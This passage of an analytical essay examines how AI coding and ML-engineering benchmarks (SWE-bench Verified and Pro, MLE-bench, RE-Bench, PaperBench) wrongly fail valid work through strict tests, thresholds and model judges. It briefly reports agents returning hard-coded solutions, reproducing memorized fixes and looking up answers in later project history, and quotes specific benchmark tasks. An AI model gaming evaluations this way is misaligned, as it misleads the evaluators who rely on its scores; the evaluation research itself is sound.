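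Neither 16% nor 23% is the false-negative rate, because a flawed task may still accept most valid fixes or almost none. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks. The loosened tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the reference fix and the patches that had passed before. When they re-graded 2,186 patches that had originally failed only the tests for the fix itself, 61% passed.

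Some of those patches are surely wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit, but the gap between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless many of the flagged tests reject valid work.

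The looser tests would give the top submission on the leaderboard 41 more passes, raising its total from 396 to 437. If all 437 are valid, the original grader failed 9% of the submission's valid attempts, and 39% of the 104 failing grades it gave were wrong, though the true figures are probably lower.

### SWE-bench Pro and its longer prompts

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which was designed to keep tests from rejecting valid solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) adds two things to the problem statement. The first is a list of requirements that people write while consulting the hidden tests. If a test checks for a particular error message, for example, a requirement gives the wording. The second is an interface section, included for tasks that need it, that names the functions and classes the tests call.

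To measure the effect of these additions, Deng and colleagues ran two models without them. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to false negatives, because an agent with less guidance produces more varied solutions and the tests accept only a few of them.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the additions also help the agent do the work. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for an online library catalog. Its requirements specify which files to change, the address of an internal service, and what to do when a search returns two books. Without this information, an agent may write code that doesn't work, and the grader would be right to fail it. Someone would have to read the failed patches to separate the two effects.

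### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the prompts, the tests and earlier attempts by models. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks twice. In the first review, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the suite). In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and classified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the suite is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of it.

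These percentages are closer to a rate for the whole suite than the 59.4% was, because the filter covered every task. But neither review included the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the percentages leave out any flaws the filter missed.

OpenAI sorted the problems into four main types, which affect scores in different ways.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Main effect on grades |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details of the code that the prompt does not specify | False negatives |
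| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and an agent could not reasonably infer | False negatives |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt contradicts the tests or points toward the wrong behavior | False negatives |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests barely check the requested feature | False positives |

In OpenAI's worked example, the hidden test contradicts the prompt. The agent has to write code that turns entries in a book's table of contents into lines of text, with vertical bars between the parts. The prompt specifies the format, including the spacing. Its example line for a chapter called "Chapter 1" on page 1 starts with one space, followed by a bar, the title, another bar and the page number. The hidden test requires the same line with two spaces at the start and compares the lines character by character, so an agent that follows the prompt's format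 exactly fails the task.

The types can also overlap. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from the project flipt. The original programmers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and their tests recorded the mistake. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the correct result is true, but the test requires false. The grader therefore fails correct code and passes code that repeats the bug.

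The same audit found that lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an address. OpenAI's engineers found more lenient tests than its AI agents did, choosing low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the suite, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. If these are all among the tasks counted as broken, subtracting them leaves 24.7% of the suite in the engineers' review and 23.3% in the agents'. So the two reviews differ mostly on lenient tests, and both suggest that nearly a quarter of the tasks have a defect that mainly causes false negatives.

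Aggarwal and Hu's pair of models flagged more, 258 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks (35%). This figure is less certain than theirs for SWE-bench Verified because they had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure how often the models wrongly flag one. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports another audit, by the company Datacurve, which found wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, counting both valid work rejected and invalid work accepted. Datacurve is promoting a competing benchmark, so its figure needs independent confirmation.

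### How a model can score 80.3% on this suite

OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%.

A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482. A model that solved all the remaining tasks would still have to pass 105 broken ones to reach 587. By the agent review's lower count of broken tasks, it would have to pass 56.

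Weak tests explain some of these passes, since low coverage makes a task easier to pass than it should be. But low coverage was the main problem in only about 69 tasks by the engineers' count and about 30 by the agent review's. Even if the model passed all of them, 36 passes would be unexplained by the first count and 26 by the second. Unless the reviewers were wrong about those tasks, the model passed at least a few dozen whose main defect should have made valid work fail. OpenAI gives no breakdown of these passes, so what follows is inference from other evidence.

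Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks on SWE-bench Verified where the tests require something the prompt leaves open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message, yet nearly all the top submissions passed. Some of these passes were probably good guesses. A strict test is an obstacle only to an agent that makes a different choice from the original programmer, and many choices have an obvious default. An agent can also study the surrounding code and copy its conventions.

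Memorization is another possible cause. In its earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, needed a new parameter called edit_only, which the prompt does not clearly require. The model's reasoning referred to Django adding a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the prompt for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI found less of this on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix word for word, so memorization is a weaker explanation for the 80.3%.

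An agent may also look up the answer during the run, since the project's later history contains the fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* therefore describes deleting all history after the issue and blocking network access. One Claude model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the company Cursor blocked access to both the later history and the network, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor summarizing Cursor's work.

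Strict tests are also more misleading when some agents have memorized or copied the original solution. An agent that works out its own fix may fail because it chose a different name from the one the tests require, while an agent that reproduces the original fix also reproduces the name. The first agent then scores lower, even though it did more of what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Part of the rise from 23.3% is unrelated to grading. That figure matches GPT-5's score at its medium setting in a test where Deng and colleagues limited each run to 50 steps and $2. At its high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in their main results, where they do not mention the cost limit.

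### The argument against a single reference solution

These audits treat strict tests as defects in particular tasks. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to the method itself. A benchmark of this kind is supposed to measure whether the agent solved the problem, but tests taken from the original pull request measure whether the agent's code fits one programmer's design, including which functions exist and what inputs they take. The two measures agree only if the task is specified so tightly that the agent has to make the same decisions as that programmer. Real work is seldom specified that tightly, because developers ask agents to design an interface or reorganize a module, where choosing among reasonable designs is part of the job.

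The tests run the code rather than compare it with the reference line by line, so different solutions can and do pass. Aggarwal and Hu found 157 tasks on SWE-bench Verified that at least 90% of the top submissions solved, with patches that on average shared at most half of their changed lines. Their judges also flagged fewer than a quarter of the suite. For short bug fixes, then, tests from a single pull request often work well enough.

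The objection is stronger for longer tasks, which matter most for measuring autonomy. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 13% of the tasks that annotators expected to take a person under 15 minutes, 25% of those expected to take 15 minutes to an hour, and 58% of those expected to take longer. The last group had only 45 tasks, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 71%, but the trend is clear. A longer task involves more decisions, and so more chances to differ from the original programmer.

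Gorinova and colleagues also point out that the tests cannot measure whether the code is well organized. METR found that a patch can pass every test and still be one that maintainers would refuse to merge. Loosening the tests would not help with that.

### Repairs and what they cost

SWE-bench Pro's prompts tell the agent which names and messages the tests expect. This removes many false negatives, but people have to write the extra text and can introduce new errors, as happened in the table-of-contents task. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that with the full prompt, the benchmark tests whether a model can carry out a detailed specification rather than resolve ambiguity. The LessWrong audit found that the requirements often go well beyond what the tests need, which leaves the agent fewer decisions than a working programmer would have.

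Loosening the tests keeps the original prompt and can be very cheap. Aggarwal and Hu spent about $7 on model calls to revise the tests for 108 tasks. The revisions for 93 tasks passed their checks, and the model left the tests for the other 15 unchanged. But the checks only confirm that a test still fails on the unrepaired code, so a test can pass them and still be too lenient. For example, the revised test for pylint's data folder would accept a temporary folder that nothing in the issue supports.

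A more thorough solution is to write new tests that check only behavior. Datacurve did this for DeepSWE, its suite of 113 tasks. It says the grader accepts any solution with the correct observable behavior, whatever the code's names or structure, and never uses the reference solution. Gorinova and colleagues recommend several techniques for writing such tests, including property tests and differential tests. A property test checks a rule that every correct solution must obey, such as that a sorted list contains the same items as the original. A differential test runs the agent's program and other implementations on the same inputs and compares the results.

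If two correct programs handle an unusual input differently, a differential test will report a mismatch, and a person still has to judge whether the difference matters. Gorinova and colleagues suggest that benchmarks with a single reference solution should at least state which of its behaviors are required and which are incidental. Specifying this takes skilled labor for every task, whereas old pull requests were attractive mainly because they already had tests.

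Benchmark designers can also collect several correct solutions and check that the tests accept all of them. This would catch many mistakes like the one with get_annotation, where any second solution would probably have used another name. But the designers have to obtain and verify those solutions, and an agent may still find a valid approach that none of them uses.

Even tests written to allow for alternatives can depend on details of the reference fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for making the tests in SWE-bench Verified catch more wrong patches, and it includes explicit steps to avoid this dependence. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the method's developers then inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that were still tied to particular behavior of the reference. They revised or removed those tests. The final version rejected 2,184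 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, and some of those rejections may also be false negatives.

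## Submission formats and score thresholds in machine-learning engineering tasks

Machine-learning engineering tasks mostly avoid the trouble with hidden software tests because the grader measures a result, such as a model's accuracy or a program's running time, and any method that gets a good result should pass. But the grader can still reject valid work if it can't read the format of the submission or if the passing score is set too high.

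### From a measurement to a score

Such a grader usually reads the submission, checks that it follows the rules, measures it, and converts the measurement into a score. Each step can go wrong in its own way, as these invented examples show.

| Step | How the grader can lose valid work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read the submission | It cannot read the file | The predictions are good, but a column has the wrong name |
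| Check the rules | A rule against cheating also catches honest work | A faster program gives outputs that differ from the original's in the last decimal place |
| Measure the result | The scoring run crashes or gives an unlucky reading | A process that the agent left running fills the GPU's memory, so the submitted model does not load |
| Convert it to a score | The cutoff is in the wrong place | The accuracy equals the stated target, but the grader requires more |

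Measurement noise makes a cutoff risky for any agent that stops as soon as it reaches the target. Suppose the target is a thirtyfold speed-up and repeated timings of the same program vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the agent stops at a true speed-up of 30.3, the grader's timing will fall below 30 about 31% of the time. An agent that keeps improving the program until it reaches 32 will fail less than once in a thousand tries.

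Time limits lower scores without causing false negatives, because the grader never receives the better models that agents would have produced with more time. MLE-bench, a suite of 75 Kaggle competitions, gives agents 24 hours for each one. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts under this limit and 11.8% when they allowed 100 hours.

Some losses in the longer runs are harder to classify. Every hour, Chan and colleagues graded the solution that the agent's scaffold, AIDE, had selected as its best. The number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE's selection method is imperfect and it had replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one. The grader scored the submitted file correctly, but the lack of a medal did not mean that the agent had never found a good enough solution.

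### The normalized score in RE-Bench

The seven research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench have raw scores in different units, so the benchmark converts them to a common scale. The starting solution, which the agent receives at the beginning, scores 0, and the reference solution scores 1:

normalized score = (*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

Here *s* is the agent's raw score, *s*₀ is the starting solution's and *s*₁ is the reference solution's. Suppose the task is to speed up a program that takes 300 seconds, and the reference solution takes 60. An agent that cuts the time to 120 seconds scores (120 − 300) / (60 − 300), or 0.75. A program faster than the reference scores above 1, and one slower than the original scores below 0.

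An invalid submission has no raw score for this formula. If the evaluators record it as 0, a program that matches the reference but breaks a rule gets the same score as one the agent never touched. A wrong rejection then distorts the agent's average far more than ordinary measurement error does. For example, an agent that scores 0.8 on five runs averages 0.67 if a sixth, equally good run is rejected.

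Evaluators need validity rules because agents do cheat. Kirgis and colleagues cite the RE-Bench paper among their sources for agents that returned hard-coded solutions on programming tasks. When the task is to make a program faster, the natural rule of requiring identical outputs would reject many honest speed-ups, because faster programs often change the last digits, for example by storing numbers with less precision. A rule with a generous tolerance, however, might accept a program that skips part of the calculation.

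How much this hurts an honest agent depends on the feedback it gets. If it can run the complete scoring program while it works, it will learn that its outputs differ too much and can try something else. If it sees only the running time, it may spend the remaining hours improving a program that is already invalid.

Kwa and colleagues set the cutoff for passing a RE-Bench task at an average of human scores, which depends on the scoring scale. Suppose two people attempt the task above, and one reaches 60 seconds and the other 260. On a linear scale, their average score corresponds to a running time of 160 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the time earns the same credit, it corresponds to about 125 seconds. An agent that reaches 140 seconds therefore passes on the linear scale and fails on the logarithmic one, with the same program and the same human results. Neither scale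 is wrong, so this is hardly a false negative unless the instructions specified a particular target. But a fail this close to the cutoff is weak evidence that the agent is less able than the people were.

### Competition files in MLE-bench

In MLE-bench the agent can use almost any method, as long as it submits its predictions as a CSV file, a plain-text table.

The agent can also check its file before it finishes. A local server runs the grader on the file and returns either a confirmation that the file is valid or an error message. The agent can use the server as often as it likes but never sees the score. People on Kaggle can often make up to five submissions a day and see a score each time. So the agents get more help with the format than the human competitors did, but less with the predictions.

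Even so, many files were invalid. Chan and colleagues report how many attempts led to a submission and how many led to a valid one. The first two columns below come from subtracting those figures. AIDE is a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, while MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds.

| Model and scaffold | No file | Invalid file | Valid file | Won a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
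| o1-preview, AIDE | 1.6% | 15.6% | 82.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 29.3% | 15.8% | 54.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 31.1% | 17.8% | 51.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 53.7% | 19.0% | 27.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 40.9% | 7.1% | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 34.4% | 21.3% | 44.3% | 0.8% |

Between 7% and 21% of all attempts ended with a file that the grader rejected. Of the files that agents submitted, the grader rejected 12% for GPT-4o with OpenHands, 16% for o1-preview and 41% for Llama. In the transcripts, agents did not always use the checking server, even though their prompts encouraged them to.

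These rejections probably prevented few medals. About 20% of o1-preview's valid files won a medal. If its invalid files had contained equally good predictions, repairing them all would have raised its score from 16.9% to about 20%. The gain would likely be smaller, since an agent that gets the format wrong has often made other mistakes. In every other row of the table, more attempts failed because they produced no file than because the file was invalid. Some of these runs ended early because the agent ran a command that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, and the agents rarely mentioned how long their code would take.

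Invalid files may also have become much rarer. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a later system whose developers report a near-perfect rate of successful submissions on the same 75 competitions and medals in 43.56% of them. If nearly every file is valid, the format can explain almost none of the remaining failures.

MLE-bench's rules against cheating can disqualify a submission even if the file is readable. The agent may not write predictions from its own knowledge or look up solutions online, and a language model checks the logs for violations. Another program compares the agent's code with the 50 leading public notebooks for the competition. Chan and colleagues disqualify any attempt that is more than 60% similar to one of them and flag it for further review. This could disqualify an honest agent, because short programs for standard problems tend to look alike. That does not seem to have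 happened in the original experiments. The similarity check on every medal-winning submission found no evidence of plagiarism, and manual inspection of the log checker's flags found no rule-breaking.

### Medals on a different test set

MLE-bench gives a medal if the agent's score would have ranked high enough on Kaggle's private leaderboard. The required rank depends on how many teams took part.

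| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, the top 150 get at least a bronze medal and the top 13 get gold. To win bronze, the agent has to match the score of the team in 150th place.

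But that team's score often comes from different test data. Kaggle frequently keeps a competition's test set private after the competition ends, so Chan and colleagues made a new one from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. For a competition on New York taxi fares, 10% would have produced a test set 100 times larger than the original, so they kept the original ratio of training to test data.

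When all competitors are scored on the same test set, a harder set lowers every score but leaves the ranking much the same. If an agent is scored on a different test set but held to the original cutoff, the difference in difficulty can decide whether it wins a medal. Suppose the bronze cutoff is 91.5% accuracy, and the agent's model would have scored 92% on the original data. If the new test set lowers every model's score by one point, the agent scores 91% and misses a medal it deserved. If the new set raises every score by one point, a model that would have scored 91% on the original data gets 92% and wins a medal it did not earn.

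Chance can have the same effect even when the two sets are equally hard on average. On a new test set of 2,000 examples, the measured accuracy of a model that is truly 92% accurate has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the model will score below 91.5% about one time in five. Leaderboard positions in a large competition can depend on smaller differences than that.

Chan and colleagues checked for such problems by confirming that each competition's example submission scored similarly on both test sets, and that example and gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. These checks should catch a badly made test set, but an example submission is often a placeholder with poor predictions. Agreement at the bottom and top of the scale does not rule out a small error near the bronze cutoff, where it matters most. The researchers expect agents' scores to be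 comparable with human ones "especially on average", which seems fair, though the claim is weaker for any one competition.

Taking the test set out of the training data leaves the agent with about 10% less data than the original competitors had, which probably lowers its score slightly. But agents also have newer methods and tools than those competitors did, which makes medals easier to win. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this second effect, and it may well be the larger one for a competition from years ago.

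One wrong medal decision changes the result more when the suite is small. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of a selection of seven easier MLE-bench competitions (85.71%), with one run of each. One wrong decision at a cutoff would change that result by 14 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for one run of all 75 competitions.

### METR's threshold error

MLE-bench uses the cutoffs that its instructions imply. In METR's threshold tasks, the instructions set a score for the agent to reach, but the grader required the agent to exceed it. Anthropic says there were "several" such tasks but gives no exact number.

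The difference between meeting a target and exceeding it mattered because many scores move in steps, whereas a continuous measurement almost never lands exactly on a target. If a test set has 200 examples and the target is 90%, an agent needs 180 correct answers to meet the target and 181 to exceed it. A model with a true accuracy of 90% gets exactly 180 about 9% of the time. An agent can also hit some targets exactly on purpose, for example by shrinking a model to a stated size, and it would then fail every time. Anthropic's description also fits a grader that required a clearly higher score than the instructions did. In that case, agents that stopped early would have failed on continuous measurements too.

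Anthropic says its own Claude models were among those penalized. It has an interest in saying so, but the explanation doesn't depend on its word about Claude, because any agent that followed the instructions exactly would have had the same problem. Agents that kept going were not penalized, so the error could change how two models rank as well as lower their scores.

The size of the threshold error's effect is harder to establish. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on HCAST, citing a December 2025 METR post on X. That bug is probably the threshold error, since Anthropic also describes a scoring fault in METR's tasks that hurt Claude models, but neither account connects the two.

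"Performance" could mean either the share of tasks the model passed or its time horizon. Kirgis and colleagues also report a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which is the percentage-point difference between 78% and 95%. The 16% could likewise be a difference in pass rates. If it refers to the time horizon, which METR measures in minutes, it must be a relative change.

METR's published time horizons do not settle the matter. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 113 minutes. A 16% correction would have raised that to between 131 and 135 minutes, depending on whether the percentage is taken of the original or the corrected figure. In January 2026, METR listed 122 minutes for the same model on the original suite, an increase of only 8%. That release refers to scoring errors in general but does not mention the threshold error. The list of updates on METR's time-horizon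 page does not mention it either, though it records the correction of a statistical mistake in March 2026.

Whatever it measures, the 16% is small compared with the uncertainty in a single time horizon. The 95% confidence interval for the 122-minute estimate is 59 to 252 minutes, and moving the same tasks to new evaluation software changed the estimate to 164. But METR calculates the interval by resampling its tasks and runs, so it accounts for an unlucky selection of tasks but not for a grader that consistently fails one kind of agent. More runs with the same grader would narrow the interval without removing that error.

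For such tasks, changing the grader is better than changing the instructions, because the people whose working times define each task's length were aiming for the same target. If new instructions asked agents for the highest score possible, the agents would be doing a different and probably longer task than the one METR timed, which would undermine the comparison with human times.

### Whether the format is part of the skill

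It makes sense for a benchmark of autonomous work to count most format failures as real failures. An agent that trains an excellent model but submits an unreadable file has not finished the job. Kaggle also checks the validity of people's files, and MLE-bench let its agents check theirs any number of times without penalty. Reading instructions and checking work before submitting it are ordinary parts of engineering. They matter even more when an agent works alone for a day, because nobody is there to fix errors such as a misnamed column.

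Whether a format error should count as a failure can depend on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether a model can train good predictors learns little from a misnamed column, which a user could fix in a minute. A developer could also raise the model's score by adding an automatic format check to the scaffold, without making the model any better at machine learning. An evaluator with this purpose should repair the rejected files, grade them again and report both results. Chan and colleagues report submissions, valid submissions and medals separately, which helps readers see how much format errors could have lowered the results.

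Neither argument justifies a hidden requirement. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. For file formats, it seems reasonable to count an error message as part of that description if the agent can get one before it finishes. A format failure is then real if the agent could have learned the rule in time and the grader applied the same rule. By this standard, most of MLE-bench's invalid files are real failures, even where the written description was vague, because the checking server used the grader itself. In METR's threshold tasks, by contrast, the grader did not apply the stated rule.

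Evaluators can apply the standard in two steps. The first is to repair the rejected file mechanically, without using knowledge of the right answers. Renaming a column or reordering rows is a fair repair, but filling in missing predictions is not, since that would complete work the agent left undone. If the repaired file passes, the format was the only obstacle. The second step is to check whether the instructions or error messages state the rule the file broke. If they do, the agent was at fault. If they don't, and the agent could not reasonably have inferred the rule, the grader produced a false negative.

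Results from other agents help with the cases in between. When a frontier model fails a task on all of many attempts, Anthropic regards a broken task as the most likely explanation. In MLE-bench, 84% of the files o1-preview submitted were valid, so most of the formats were clearly possible to get right. But that average covers 75 competitions and would hardly change if one of them had a format that no agent could work out, so evaluators need to look at the rate of invalid files for each competition.

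## Rubrics and language-model judges in research-replication tasks

A leaderboard cutoff can grade a Kaggle model, but no single measurement shows whether an agent has replicated a research paper. PaperBench therefore splits each paper into many small criteria and has a language model judge them one at a time. This gives the agent partial credit, but it can lose credit for valid work if a criterion is too narrow or the judge misreads what the agent did.

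### How PaperBench scores a replication

Starace and colleagues took their 20 papers from the spotlight and oral presentations at ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors then checked it with them over several rounds. Each rubric is a tree. Its root is the requirement that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced, its branches cover the individual contributions, and each leaf is a single requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes.

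There are three types of leaf, and the judge gets different evidence for each.

| Leaf type | What the judge decides | What the judge sees | Leaves in the 20 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Does the code implement this correctly? | Documentation, source code, reproduction script | 3,674 |
| Execution | Did running the script carry out this step? | The same, plus the script's log | 4,076 |
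| Result Match | Does the outcome agree with the paper? | Documentation, script, log and output files, but no source code | 566 |

The agent has to submit a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all its experiments. When the attempt ends, the evaluators copy the submission to a fresh machine with one GPU and run the script there, so that the agent gets no credit for numbers it simply typed into a results file. The judge then gives each leaf a 1 or a 0, and every criterion higher up gets the weighted average of the criteria directly below it:

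score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

The *s* values are the scores of the *k* criteria below, and the *w* values are weights the rubric's writers chose by importance. The root score is the agent's score for the paper.

Suppose a rubric has a main experiment with weight 3 and a side experiment with weight 1. Each experiment has a Code Development leaf with weight 2, an Execution leaf with weight 1, and a Result Match leaf with weight 1. An agent that writes correct code for both experiments but submits a script that crashes scores 50%. If the judge also wrongly rejects the code for the main experiment, the score drops to 12.5%, because that leaf accounts for three-eighths of the total.

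### How one fault fails many leaves

A submission without a reproduction script gets zero on every Execution and Result Match leaf. Across the 20 papers, these are 4,642 of the 8,316 leaves (56%). The share ranges from 5% for a paper on predicting what a model will forget to 94% for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations. The effect on the score also depends on the weights. A script that crashes in its first minute lowers the score nearly as much as a missing one, because none of the later steps run.

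This is usually the agent's own failure, since the instructions describe the machine and advise the agent to test the script before submitting it. But the instructions also allow the script up to seven days, while Starace and colleagues set a cutoff of 12 hours. No agent lost results, because every script finished, in 5.5 minutes on average. A stronger agent whose script trained models for a full day would have lost every result produced after the cutoff, despite staying within the stated limit.

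The judge can also miss evidence that is in the submission. If the submission is too long to read in full, the judge ranks the files by relevance to the leaf and reads at most ten. It is nevertheless instructed to assume that it has all the files and to treat anything missing as a failure. If one settings file fixes the learning rate for every experiment and the judge repeatedly leaves that file out, it may fail every leaf that mentions the learning rate. This can only happen to large submissions, which more capable agents are probably more likely to produce.

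For Result Match leaves, the judge gets text files such as CSV and JSON, but no images. Agents are told in their prompt to reproduce the paper's figures, but not that the judge gets no images. An agent that saves a correct plot as an image without also saving or printing the numbers behind it therefore fails on a hidden requirement.

### What JudgeEval measured

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, for which they graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared several models' verdicts with the human ones. Precision is the share of items passed by the judge that the human graders also passed. Recall is the share of items passed by the human graders that the judge also passed, so the false-negative rate is one minus recall. F1 combines precision and recall.

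| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge because it did almost as well as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. Its F1 was 0.94 on Result Match leaves, 0.82 on Execution and 0.72 on Code Development. They published precision and recall only for all leaves together, so readers can't tell from these figures whether the judge more often wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects work on each type of leaf.

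The low figure for Code Development matters most, because agents earned nearly all their credit there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment at 21.0% overall, scored 35.4% on Code Development leaves, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match.

F1 does not show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. With precision *P* and recall *R*, the formula is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

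and swapping *P* and *R* leaves it unchanged. Imagine 200 criteria, of which a submission meets 100. A strict judge passes 75 of those and 8 of the others, for a score of 41.5%. A lenient judge passes 90 of them and 30 of the others, for a score of 60%. Both have an F1 of 0.82, but the true score is 50%.

For o3-mini, precision and recall are equal, so wrong passes and wrong failures were equally common. Together with its accuracy of 83%, this implies that the submissions met about half of the criteria, and that the judge failed about 17% of the criteria that were met and passed about 17% of those that were not. These figures are rough because the published ones are averages over five papers.

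### How one judge can understate one agent and overstate another

Scores can still be wrong when error rates are equal. The formula for the observed pass rate applies to individual criteria as well as whole attempts. Suppose all criteria have equal weight, and a judge marks as unmet 15% of the criteria that a submission meets and passes 10% of those it doesn't.

| True share of criteria met | Correctly passed | Wrongly passed | Score |
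|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 8% | 25% |
| 40% | 34% | 6% | 40% |
| 60% | 51% | 4% | 55% |
| 80% | 68% | 2% | 70% |

The judge overstates the scores of agents whose true score is below 40% and understates those above it. It also narrows the gaps between agents, so the 40 points between a true 20% and a true 60% shrink to 30. A perfect replication would score 85%.

PaperBench's results show that a judge's error rate on one set of submissions may not hold for another. In JudgeEval, the judge wrongly passed 17% of unmet criteria. At that rate, even an empty submission would score about 17%. But when o3-mini was the agent, it scored only 5.1% on Code Development leaves, where a missing script causes no automatic zeros, so the judge must have wrongly passed far fewer unmet criteria there. A likely reason is that missing code is easier to spot than a subtle mistake. Some JudgeEval submissions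 were altered versions of the authors' own code, so their mistakes were probably subtle.

If the judge almost never passes work that should fail in real submissions, but misses 17% of what those submissions achieve, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 21% should be about 25%. This is only a guess at the size of the error, since nobody has published human grades for those submissions.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

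*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) tested five judges and found that all were too lenient. Models turned a research idea into a research plan, which was graded against a rubric of yes-or-no questions. Two people independently graded 30 of the plans and agreed on 88.4% of the questions, and a third person settled the rest. The last column below is recall divided by precision, or roughly how many questions the judge passed for every 100 that people passed.

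| Judge | Precision | Recall | Passes per 100 human passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.771 | 0.878 | 114 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.911 | 122 |
| o4-mini | 0.858 | 0.918 | 107 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.970 | 132 |
| GPT-5 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 104 |

GPT-5-mini wrongly failed only 3% of the questions that a plan satisfied, but passed about a third too many overall. On JudgeEval, o3-mini passed about the right number and o1-mini about 11% too few, so language models are not lenient in every setting. A plan may be easier to overrate than code, because a sentence that only touches on a topic can seem to cover it. PaperBench's judge prompt also includes an instruction to be strict.

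A judge that compares the agent's work with a reference solution can err in the opposite direction, by rejecting valid work. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes coding benchmarks that Meta built from changes its engineers had already merged. The agent gets a summary of the change, and GPT-5.5 scores its patch from 0 to 100 against the merged one. Three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts, with one engineer per task, and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the judge had failed the agent's patch on a task whose description left out details of the merged patch, such as the values an option could take.

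That makes 9% of all verdicts wrong, so the share of failing verdicts that were wrong must be higher. The true figure may be higher still, because the engineers could read the grader's reasoning before rating its verdict, which could have swayed them to agree with it.

The two studies are consistent if the direction of the judge's error depends on what it has to compare. It finds too much when looking for evidence of a general point in a long text, and too little when looking for one engineer's choices in another programmer's patch. PaperBench requires both kinds of judgment, which may partly explain why o3-mini's errors were so evenly balanced.

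### Verdicts that change on repetition

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same work. Shahidi and colleagues studied this on two further benchmarks with 105 and 150 tasks, running every setting three times. Up to one verdict in six flipped between runs of the same setting. Some of those flips may come from the agent, which can write a different patch each time. When the same grader repeated its grading, its self-agreement was 0.81 on Scott's π, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the attempts pass, that means about one verdict in ten changed.

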